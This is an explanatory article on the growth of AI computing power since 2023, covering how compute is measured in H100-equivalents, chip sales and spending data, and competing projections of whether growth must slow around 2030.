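# The front-loaded AI chip buildout and the projected slowing of compute growth after 2030

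## How AI computing power is measured and how fast it has grown

The AI chip buildout is the rapid expansion, since 2023, of the world's supply of specialised processors for artificial intelligence and of the data centres that hold them. These processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, do the large amount of simple arithmetic needed to train AI models and run them for users. Nvidia makes most of them, as graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon have their own, the TPU and the Trainium. Demand rose sharply after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI. The industry now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and much of it comes from the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and data-centre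 owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Epoch AI estimates that these five companies held about 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025.

AI models have become more capable as the computing power used for AI, or "compute", has increased. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the growth of compute since 2010 as a major driver of progress in the field. But part of the recent growth came from raising shares that have a ceiling, such as the share of tech companies' cash spent on chips, so some analysts expect a slowdown around 2030. Others think growth can continue. Judging this disagreement requires knowing which kind of compute is meant, because "AI compute" can refer to at least four things that have been growing at different speeds.

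### Four quantities and one unit

AI chips vary widely in power, so Epoch AI measures their combined computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts another chip to H100e by dividing its peak rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers written with eight binary digits, a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The ratings come from specification sheets, and chips usually perform below them in practice.

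The **compute stock** is the total computing power of all AI chips that exist, or that are in operation, at a given date. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but fewer were running because chips take time to reach a data centre and be installed. Epoch AI estimates that the operating stock was about 16 million H100e if this takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. **Compute additions** are the computing power of the chips sold or installed in a given period. The stock is the sum of all past additions, minus the computing power of chips that have been scrapped.

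**One developer's compute** is the computing power a single AI company can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a roughly 17-fold increase in two years. The last figure has a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and it is better supported than most because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres.

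**Training compute** is the total number of operations used to train one model, whereas the other three measures are speeds, in operations per second. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 operations. A hundred thousand H100s would take about a month to do that many operations at their full rated 8-bit speed, and longer in practice. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), though data on closed models has been sparse since early 2025.

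One chain of multiplication connects the four:

training compute = world stock × the developer's share of it × the part of the developer's chips on this run × the length of the run × the efficiency achieved

The growth rates differ because each factor can change independently. In 2025 the world stock roughly tripled while OpenAI's compute quadrupled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. A company's training runs can also grow faster or slower than its total compute. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve its users and half for research and training. In 2024 research and training took the larger part, and most of that compute went into experiments rather than final training runs. Such a company can train a much bigger model without buying any chips, by moving chips over from other work or letting the run go on longer. Its fleet can also quadruple while its training runs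 hardly grow, if customers take up the new capacity.

### Spending and price-performance

For additions there is a simpler identity, and most arguments about future growth lean on it:

compute bought = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $19.3 billion on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 in the first quarter of 2025 at about $37,000 each, or 521,000 chips. Each chip provides about 2.5 H100e, for a total of 1.3 million H100e. The same money would have bought 0.77 million H100s at $25,000 each.

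The sales figures come from applying this identity to company accounts, since chipmakers seldom disclose how many chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits reported revenue among chip models, divides by an estimated average price to get units, and multiplies by each chip's rating. It estimates the number of Google TPUs from the earnings statements of Broadcom, which supplies them, and the number of Amazon Trainium chips from the size of known data centres. Most of the intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, and the Trainium estimates are the weakest.

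Nvidia has provided one outside check on the database. According to Epoch AI, the company disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025. The database's January 2026 entries add up to about 4.3 million H100s and H200s, excluding the cut-down versions for China, and 2.5 million Blackwells. Readers should therefore expect errors of about a sixth even where the evidence is best, which is tolerable for a quantity that more than doubles every year.

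The growth rate of the computing power added each year depends on growth in spending multiplied by growth in chip cost-effectiveness. The hyperscalers have been raising their capital expenditure, or capex (spending on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets), by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year. At those rates, additions should grow about 2.2× a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher, at 2.7×. The 30% is a long-run average, and a single year can differ from it because chip performance jumps when a new generation comes to market.

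### The sales record since 2022

The January 2026 entries show both factors at work. Summing them over all chips gives these totals for four selected quarters:

| Quarter | Compute sold (H100e) | Spending on chips | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | $2.8 billion | 32 |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | $12.6 billion | 42 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361,000 | $28.9 billion | 47 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892,000 | $51.2 billion | 76 |

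The rows are comparable only in pairs because Epoch AI's data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei begins in 2024. The first row also lacks a month of Google's purchases, which slightly overstates the growth that follows. Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, additions grew 5.9×, with spending on chips up about 4.5× and price-performance up about 1.3×. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, additions grew 2.9×, with spending up about 1.8× and price-performance up about 1.6× as Blackwell chips replaced Hopper chips. Growth in additions fell by half entirely because spending grew more slowly, since the chips improved faster than before.

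Two growth rates published from this database in 2026 look inconsistent. In January, Epoch AI reported growth of 3.3× a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reported growth of about 2.5× a year since 2024, after roughly 6× growth in 2023.

The January and October estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. The January estimate fits one straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, so the surge of 2023 raises its growth factor for the whole period. One year of 6× growth and two years of 2.5× growth multiply to 37.5×, or about 3.3× a year, which is close to the January estimate. The January interval of 2.7× to 4.1× excludes 2.5×, but it allows only for error in the rate and assumes that growth was steady, which it was not. The October figure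 is the better starting point for projections from today because nothing like the surge of 2023, when the industry was rushing to buy its first H100s, has happened since.

It is harder to tell whether growth has kept slowing since 2024. Some evidence suggests it has, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the further deceleration is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The identity implies such a lull, because late in a generation a dollar buys no more compute than it did a few quarters earlier, so additions grow only as fast as spending. Nvidia has begun to ship Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but Epoch AI notes that the company had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. The latest points on the curve may therefore be low, and it will take several quarters of Rubin sales to find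 out.

The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled from its second to its third fiscal quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Units rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. The third-quarter shipments had slightly more computing power than the chips sold by all the makers in the database in the last quarter of 2024. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue for the quarter, including some networking parts, at $16.7 billion, more than three times that of a year before, with $21.7 billion expected in the next quarter.

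Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year. Multiplying the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 by 2.6 gives about 40 million by autumn 2026, a rough extrapolation that is probably close.

Li's title contains a larger number because inference, the running of a finished model, depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory as well as on how fast it can calculate. To write each new word or word fragment, the chip has to read through much of the model again. Memory speeds have been improving faster than calculation speeds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put the growth of the world's total memory bandwidth at 4.1× a year and of its computing capacity at 3.4×. The capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents on long tasks grew 4.6× in the same year that their capacity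 for 8-bit operations grew 2.6×. H100-equivalents thus understate the growth in useful output, at least for this kind of work, but the long data series still use them.

The computing power of the largest single data centre also matters, because it is easier to train a very large model on chips that sit together. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. It rose from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. By November 2026 the record was held by Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX (now the owner of xAI), according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Projections made earlier that year put Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100e from July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion at a record 3.7 million at the start of 2028. That would be growth of 3.4× in eighteen months,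 compared with nearly 6× if the trend continued. The sites now known therefore fall short of the trend, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because developers may yet announce or enlarge other sites.

### What happens to the stock when additions stop growing

People often speak of compute growth "stopping" when they mean that additions stop growing. The two are far apart, as an example shows. Suppose additions have grown 2.5× a year for a long time. The stock then grows 2.5× a year too. Call today's stock 1. A year ago it was 1/2.5, or 0.4, so the last year's additions make up the other 0.6. Sixty per cent of all the computing power in the world is less than a year old. (The real figure for 2025 was higher still, about two-thirds, because the stock tripled.)

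If additions then stay flat at 0.6 a year and no chips retire, the stock grows from 1 to 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8 over the next three years. Its annual growth rate falls from 150% to 60%, then 37.5%, then 27%.

Flat additions are also a harsher assumption than flat spending. If buyers spend the same sum every year and chips go on getting 30% better per dollar, additions still rise by 30% a year. The table sets the two cases beside uninterrupted growth:

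| Years from now | Stock if additions stay flat | Stock if spending stays flat | Stock if additions keep growing 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 15.6 |

In the flat-spending case, the world has four times as much AI compute after three years as it started with, about a quarter of what the old trend would have delivered. Compute keeps growing, but the slowdown would still seriously affect anyone who had planned on the old trend.

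Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. This is reasonable while the stock is growing this fast, because old chips are a small part of it, but their share will rise once growth slows. If every chip lasted exactly five years and additions stayed at 0.6 a year, the stock would level off at 3, and all new chips would then go to replace old ones. How long AI chips actually last is disputed.

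### Headroom and front-loading

So far the example has assumed that additions stop growing. The main reason to expect them to slow is that AI chips cannot keep taking a larger share of factory output. If the world's chip factories expand by 20% a year and AI's share of their output doubles annually for three years, from 10% to 20%, 40% and then 80%, the output of AI chips grows 2.4× a year (1.2 for the larger factories times 2 for the larger share). Someone who looked only at AI chips would see three years of steady exponential growth and might well expect it to continue.

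This trend cannot continue, because once the share is 80%, it can rise by a factor of at most 1.25 before it reaches 100%. We call that remaining factor the **headroom**. If AI uses all of the headroom in the fourth year, AI chip output grows 1.5× that year and 1.2× in the fifth, the same rate as the factories. Growth is **front-loaded** when it is fast early on because it uses up headroom, and so cannot be repeated. Such growth slows even if demand never weakens and the factories expand as fast in the fifth year as in the first, as in this example, where the growth of AI chip output drops from 140% a year to 20%.

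## The case that growth must slow around 2030

The chip-factory example is one case of a general rule: a quantity that grows by taking a larger share of some whole must fall back to the whole's own growth rate once its headroom runs out. The time this takes is

years left = log(1 ÷ today's share) ÷ log(growth factor of the quantity ÷ growth factor of the whole)

The date depends little on how much headroom is left, because the time remaining depends on the logarithm of today's share. If the quantity's annual growth factor is twice that of the whole, its share doubles each year, so it takes 3.3 years to reach 100% from 10% and 6.6 years from 1%. A tenfold error in the estimate of today's share therefore shifts the date by just over three years.

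Several of the factors that determine the compute used in a frontier training run are fractions, which cannot rise above 100%. They are the developer's share of the world's compute stock, the share of its chips that it puts on the run, and the fraction of the chips' rated speed that it achieves. Runs can get longer, but not by many years, or the model would be out of date before training finished. Only the world stock has no such ceiling, and part of its recent growth came from AI's rising share of chip production and of tech companies' cash. Once all these fractions stop rising, further growth must come from the economy, which grows a few per cent a year, and from better chips.

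Spending on compute can avoid this slowdown only if the economy grows faster. If AI sped up economic growth, spending on chips could keep rising quickly while remaining a constant share of the economy. The claim that growth must slow is therefore conditional, as the people who make it generally acknowledge.

### Nesov's projection

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds dollar figures and dates to the argument. It considers training systems, meaning all the chips a company can bring together to train one model. GPT-4 was trained on the 2022 system in the table below, and Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were trained on systems of the 2024 size. The 2026 system is OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas.

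| Year | Chips | Computing power (FLOP/s) | Cost | Training compute it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2×10^18 | not given | 2×10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1×10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3×10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1×10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4×10^27 |
| 2028 (projected) | not given | 1.5×10^22 | $140 billion | 5×10^28 |

The speeds are for 16-bit operations, which these chips do about half as fast as 8-bit ones. The costs are for the whole data centre. The last column assumes a run of three and a half months at 40% of the rated speed. Other estimates by Nesov go as high as $35 billion for 2026 and $150 billion for 2028, but using them would hardly change the result.

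The computing power of a training system rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55× a year. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. From 2024 to 2026 the cost of a system rises 2.35× a year, while price-performance improves by about 1.4× a year. Nesov gets the 1.4× figure by comparing an H100 system, at about $45,000 per chip with everything included, to a Blackwell system, at about $55,000 per chip, with each chip 2.5 times as fast. The figure is close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.39× a year after inflation.

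If the cost kept rising at that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 figure "borderline plausible" and thinks the 2030 one probably cannot happen unless AI has become much more capable by then. So suppose the cost stops at $140 billion. Growth then falls from 3.55× a year to the 1.4× that comes from better hardware. Computing power that used to double in under seven months now takes just over two years. The rest is arithmetic:

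3.55^6 ≈ 2,000, so training systems grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028.

1.4^22.6 ≈ 2,000, so the next 2,000-fold increase takes more than 22 years, until about 2050.

Nesov also expects the second increase to be worth less than the first, because developers will run out of natural text to train on. The most efficient current designs, which use only a small part of the model for each word, need more text than older designs for the same amount of compute. By his estimate, a model trained on the 2028 system could use 1,400 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Developers might have only 100 trillion and need to repeat them fourteen times. In the experiments he relies on, repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about five passes and somewhat useful for up to fifteen.

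The case for a slowdown assumes, as Nesov says in the post's first sentence, that AI has not delivered "a transformative commercial success" by about 2029. In the comments, he says that a company selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world can earn on the order of $100 billion a year, as today's tech giants do. He thinks such a company could afford a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and the rest for buildings and power. If AI could do a good part of people's jobs, its market would be some portion of the tens of trillions of dollars that the world spends on labour, and the spending limit would be far higher. Nesov does not particularly expect AI to stall at the mildly useful level, but he cannot confidently rule it out, and he says that if it happened, further progress could take decades.

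### Why 2050 became 2045

One commenter on Nesov's post reached a milder slowdown by counting chips instead of dollars:

training compute = computing power per unit of chip area × area of chips produced × share of them used in one run × length of the run

For the following three years, the commenter expected annual growth of 1.35× from better chips, 1.65× from more chips and 1.5× from using a rising share of them in one run. Together these give a little over 3.3× a year, close to Nesov's 3.55×. But much of this growth is front-loaded. The share used in one run has a ceiling, and AI chip output was rising quickly because AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips. Once AI had used up the spare capacity, the commenter guessed that growth would be about 1.55× a year, with 1.3× from production and 1.2× from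 better chips.

The two then tried to explain why counting chips gave faster growth than counting dollars. The commenter suspected profit margins, since Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make and might have to lower its prices once budgets stopped rising. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most. A one-time gain of that size would shorten the 22.5 years by 2.8. If the gain came before 2029, it would also make the later slowdown look sharper, because it would raise growth only in the period that was already fast.

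He did revise his assumption about spending. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble, around 2000, cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Nesov supposed that the largest AI companies of 2050 would likewise be able to spend three times the $140 billion of the late 2020s, and that one training system would take two years' budget, or $840 billion, six times its cost in 2028. A sixfold increase in spending equals about five years of progress at 1.4× a year, so the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. Over the whole period, spending would grow 1.1× a year, which multiplied by 1.4 again gives total growth of about 1.55× a year.

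The two estimates match, but neither is strong evidence. The dot-com comparison is a single case, and its result depends on the year it stops. Hyperscalers have since kept raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, so the same comparison made a year later would give a multiple of five to seven. But at 1.4× a year, even doubling the money brings the date forward by only two years. Nesov foresees "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", with many AI companies bankrupt or irrelevant, and then a faster rise from a lower level, rather than smooth growth of 1.1× a year.

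The date is much more sensitive to the yearly growth rate than to any single gain:

| Growth of training systems after 2028 | Years to grow 2,000-fold again | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55× a year (no slowdown) | 6 | 2034 |
| 2× | 11 | 2039 |
| 1.55× | 17 | 2045 |
| 1.4× | 23 | about 2050 |
| 1.3× | 29 | 2057 |
| 1.2× | 42 | 2070 |

The most serious objection in the thread concerns the 1.4× gain in chip efficiency. A commenter asked why chips should keep improving if spending on them levelled off. Improving chips has taken more and more research, which chipmakers fund from sales. If sales stop growing, research budgets stop growing too, and efficiency gains might drop to almost nothing. Compute growth would then slow because of both flat spending and smaller efficiency gains, and the bottom rows of the table would be more accurate than Nesov's own.

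Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse. He said the 1.4× was an anchor, "something concrete to adjust predictions around", and that using it did not imply confidence in it. He also gave reasons why it might hold. Price-performance has kept improving although growth in the number of transistors on a chip has mostly stopped (another commenter thought it had only slowed). The parts of a data centre other than the chips can still get cheaper. Semiconductor research also takes many years to reach the market, so the results of research funded by the 2020s boom may arrive in the 2030s. The objector conceded that sales of phones and other devices might pay for enough research to keep transistor density rising. Nobody in the thread had data that could settle the matter, so the projection should be given as a range, from the early 2040s to well past 2060.

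Training runs may also get longer. When hardware improves quickly, a company that trains for a year risks losing to one that waits and then trains for three months on better chips. This risk shrinks as hardware growth slows, so Nesov expects runs to last longer than three and a half months. Training for a full year would multiply training compute by 3.4, as much as three to four years of growth at the slow rate, but a company can make this gain only once.

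One commenter thought that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the hardware they already have.

### What 2026 has done to the assumptions

Nesov was about right on the size of the 2026 systems. His figure for Abilene is equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s, the size projected for Colossus 2 from July 2026. His growth rate of 3.55× a year is also close to the rate at which the record for the largest single data centre has been rising, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.3× a year.

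The 2028 system looks likely to be late. It would need the computing power of 15 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion, the largest site known for the start of that year, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. A developer can spread a run over several sites, so this does not rule the system out. But Nesov himself had doubts in 2025, because companies were not talking enough about 5-gigawatt (GW) sites, the size he thought $140 billion of hardware would need. He considered 2 GW more likely for 2028, with 5 GW following between 2029 and 2031. By 2026 he had lowered his estimate of training compute for a 2028 model from 5×10^28 to 2×10^28 operations. If the large systems come late, the fast period ends at a lower level or lasts a little longer, and the slow period still follows.

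His assumption that companies would use each new system to train a model of matching size is out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. That is at most five times the compute of GPT-4, after four years in which training systems grew 160-fold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure, the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text. Nesov replied there that, because Kaplan said "most", the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more.

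The disclosure weakens the case for a slowdown in one respect. A system of the 2026 size can train a model with about 4×10^27 operations, 40 times the level Kaplan gives. A developer with such a system could therefore keep raising its training compute by 3.55× a year for almost three years without buying more chips, by taking chips away from experiments and customers. Nesov's projection leaves out this source of headroom, which a developer can use only once. The disclosure also means that a hardware slowdown would limit a company's experiments and the number of customers it can serve before it limited the size of its models.

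Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, a slightly slower rate than his price-performance figure implies. At that rate, the 1.3× row of the table would apply, although a dollar bought 1.6 times as much compute in the third quarter of 2025 as a year earlier.

AI companies are much closer to commercial success than they were when Nesov wrote. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in a single quarter. At its recent pace, OpenAI would pass $100 billion in the summer of 2027. That would only bring it to the level Nesov associates with an ordinary tech giant, and a $770 billion training system needs much more. Still, the two companies got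 this far in about a year, and Nesov's deadline is 2029. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the buildout.

### The frontier developers' share of world compute

In his exchange with the commenter who counted chips, Nesov said that one company's share of the global chip market did not seem meaningful to him unless it was heading towards an extreme. A year later, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares might be heading that way.

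He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Including xAI raises the share to 20–30%, and adding the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta probably still leaves it under half. The rest of the compute runs recommendation systems for social media and advertising, smaller developers' models, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and AI for images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI's median estimates, published in September 2026, were 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Together, that is 18% of operational compute if chips take one quarter to install, and 24% if they take two.

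In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 4× while the world's grew about 3×. If the world's compute keeps growing at that rate and the two companies' combined compute grows at OpenAI's rate, their share rises by a third every year. Starting from 20%, it passes 80% within five years, around the end of 2030. It would reach 100% a few months later, which cannot happen in practice, so their growth has to slow before then. If four or five developers grow this fast instead of two, they start from a larger share and reach the limit sooner.

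Long before that point, a company that wants a larger share has to take compute from someone else. Cloud providers have already committed much of their compute under long contracts. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute but did not increase the world's total or the frontier developers' combined share. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, as one would expect when buyers compete for a supply that cannot grow as fast as they want.

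Newer figures allow a check on the assumed growth rates. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Reports collected by Epoch AI put its 2025 spending at about $6.8 billion, so its growth has lately been somewhat above 4×. OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion in 2026, after about $16 billion in 2025, is consistent with 3× growth.

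These are growth rates of spending. Compute grows faster than spending if each dollar rents more compute over time, so the table below gives two versions. In the first, a dollar keeps renting the same amount of compute, which is possible while the market is tight. In the second, it rents 30% more each year, in line with the long-run improvement in chips. Both start from the September medians and use the latest growth rate of world capacity, 2.6× a year instead of 3×.

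| End of | Josh You's illustration | November 2026 rates, same compute per dollar | November 2026 rates, 30% more compute per dollar each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 2026 | 27% | 24% | 31% |
| 2027 | 36% | 32% | 54% |
| 2028 | 47% | 44% | 96% |
| 2029 | 63% | 61% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | 86% | over 100% |

If rental terms stay flat, the newer figures match the original illustration almost exactly, although Anthropic now accounts for most of the rise. If terms improve, the headroom is gone by the end of 2028. Slower growth in the world's compute would make the headroom run out sooner, because the same purchases would take up a larger share of a smaller total.

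None of these columns is a forecast, since both companies may slow down for reasons of their own. OpenAI's internal plans already suggest a slowdown. It plans to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5× a year, compared with 3× before, though its computing power would grow faster than that because newer chips do more per watt. The share argument holds even if the companies never reach the ceiling, as long as they cannot keep growing faster than the world total for much longer than four or five years, and the estimates agree that they cannot.

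For them to keep growing at 4× a year after that, the whole buildout would have to grow at 4× a year. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that capital expenditure would have to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. If chips improve by 30% a year, spending would have to grow about 3.1× a year. He takes $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, as a plausible level of AI capital expenditure for 2027. At that growth rate, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of everything the world now produces. He concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically, which is much the same condition as Nesov's.

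The two arguments describe successive slowdowns. When the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute, their compute growth falls from about 4× a year to the growth rate of the world total, currently 2.6×. When spending also stops rising, growth falls further, towards the 1.4× or 1.55× a year given in the LessWrong exchange. The first slowdown could come before 2030 even if investors remain enthusiastic, and the second depends on how much AI earns.

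The compute stock would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, as in the earlier example. AI progress could also continue if growth in frontier compute slows, because companies can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Josh You writes that there is "no reason to expect a progress 'wall' in 2029" in that case.

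## The case that growth can continue past 2030

People who doubt that compute growth must slow after 2030 point out that much larger training runs look physically possible, that AI revenue is rising fast enough to pay for more chips, and that earlier predictions of a slowdown were inaccurate.

### What the industry could build by 2030

When Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* in August 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 4× a year. The study examined whether electricity, chips, training data or a "latency wall" might break this trend before 2030. The latency wall limits how much training fits into a run of a given length. A model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time because signals have to pass through the model's layers in order and travel between chips. Making the batches larger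 helps only up to a point.

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 GW | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, many US sites together | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 100 million H100e (20–400 million) | 9×10^29 (1×10^29 to 5×10^30) |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | not applicable | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

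Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and matches the trend of 4× growth per year. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. It left open whether companies would be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Epoch AI estimated the power requirement by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. Epoch AI's best guess was that the best-supplied American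 company could get 8 GW by spreading a run over many sites.

The same run would need almost 20 million H100e. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's production, production would have to reach about 100 million. This looks easier now than it did in 2024, because the world's stock was about 40 million H100e in autumn 2026 and one more year of growth at 2.6× would take it past 100 million. If the 100 million refers to a single year's production, reaching it would take two years. Training runs have fallen behind the trend, as developers have used many of the new chips for other things. The trend implied a run of about 8×10^26 operations for 2026, 1.6 times the size of Grok 4's.

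A second report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, followed in September 2025. Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on hardware costing around $200 billion, and the largest training run to need about 10 GW. It expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow 2.3× a year, slightly less than the 2.6× of the latest year. AI developers' revenue was tripling annually, and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

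The report also gave reasons why growth might slow. Investors might lose confidence, governments might regulate AI tightly, or chips and electricity might run short. Training runs that need more than a few gigawatts might be too hard to organise by 2030. If models stopped improving much, companies might cut training spending and concentrate on serving existing models cheaply. Epoch AI thought that spending plans already supported growth until 2028. After that, the case for continued growth depended on AI being able to speed up a meaningful part of remote work.

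Both reports stop at 2030, so neither shows that growth continues after it, and the 2024 study's estimates leave little room for further growth. Its central estimate for chips would allow a training run 4.5 times larger than the one the study found feasible, which is about one more year of growth at 4× a year. Its highest estimate for power would allow a run ten times larger than the feasible one, which is less than two more years of growth. Chip and power supplies would keep rising after 2030, but more slowly, and each at its own rate.

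The 2025 forecast also depends heavily on frontier runs having room to take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI noted that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the installed total while it was under way, and so could grow faster than the total. But if the total grows 2.3× a year, it grows 64-fold in five years. For a run to grow 1,000-fold in that time without lasting longer, its share has to rise almost 16-fold, from 2.5% to 39%. Even if the total grows 2.6× a year, the share reaches 21%. One developer seems unlikely to go much beyond that, so the forecast of fast growth up to 2030 also implies slower growth soon after.

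### A spending limit that moves

Nesov's $140 billion limit on a training system can change, because what a company can afford depends on what AI earns, which depends partly on compute. Better models bring in more revenue, and revenue, or just the prospect of it, attracts capital. The company spends that capital on compute, which it uses to make better models and serve more customers. This is what You and Bye call the compute feedback loop.

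When chips are scarce, the loop can work even without better models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. A company in this position can earn more by adding chips. But it often has to buy them before it knows how much demand there will be, so it risks buying too many, which shrinks its margins, or too few, which drives customers away.

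A little algebra shows when the loop can sustain itself. Suppose companies spend a fixed share of their revenue on compute, and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year. For compute to keep growing 2.6× a year, revenue then has to double annually. Whether it does depends on how much revenue the additional compute brings in. If revenue is proportional to compute raised to some power e, with e below 1, growth settles at 1.3^(1/(1−e)):

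| Effect on revenue of doubling compute | e | Growth of compute the loop sustains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.3× a year |
| Up 41% | 0.5 | 1.7× a year |
| Up 62% | 0.7 | 2.4× a year |
| Up 74% | 0.8 | 3.7× a year |
| Doubles | 1 | Speeds up every year until something else limits it |

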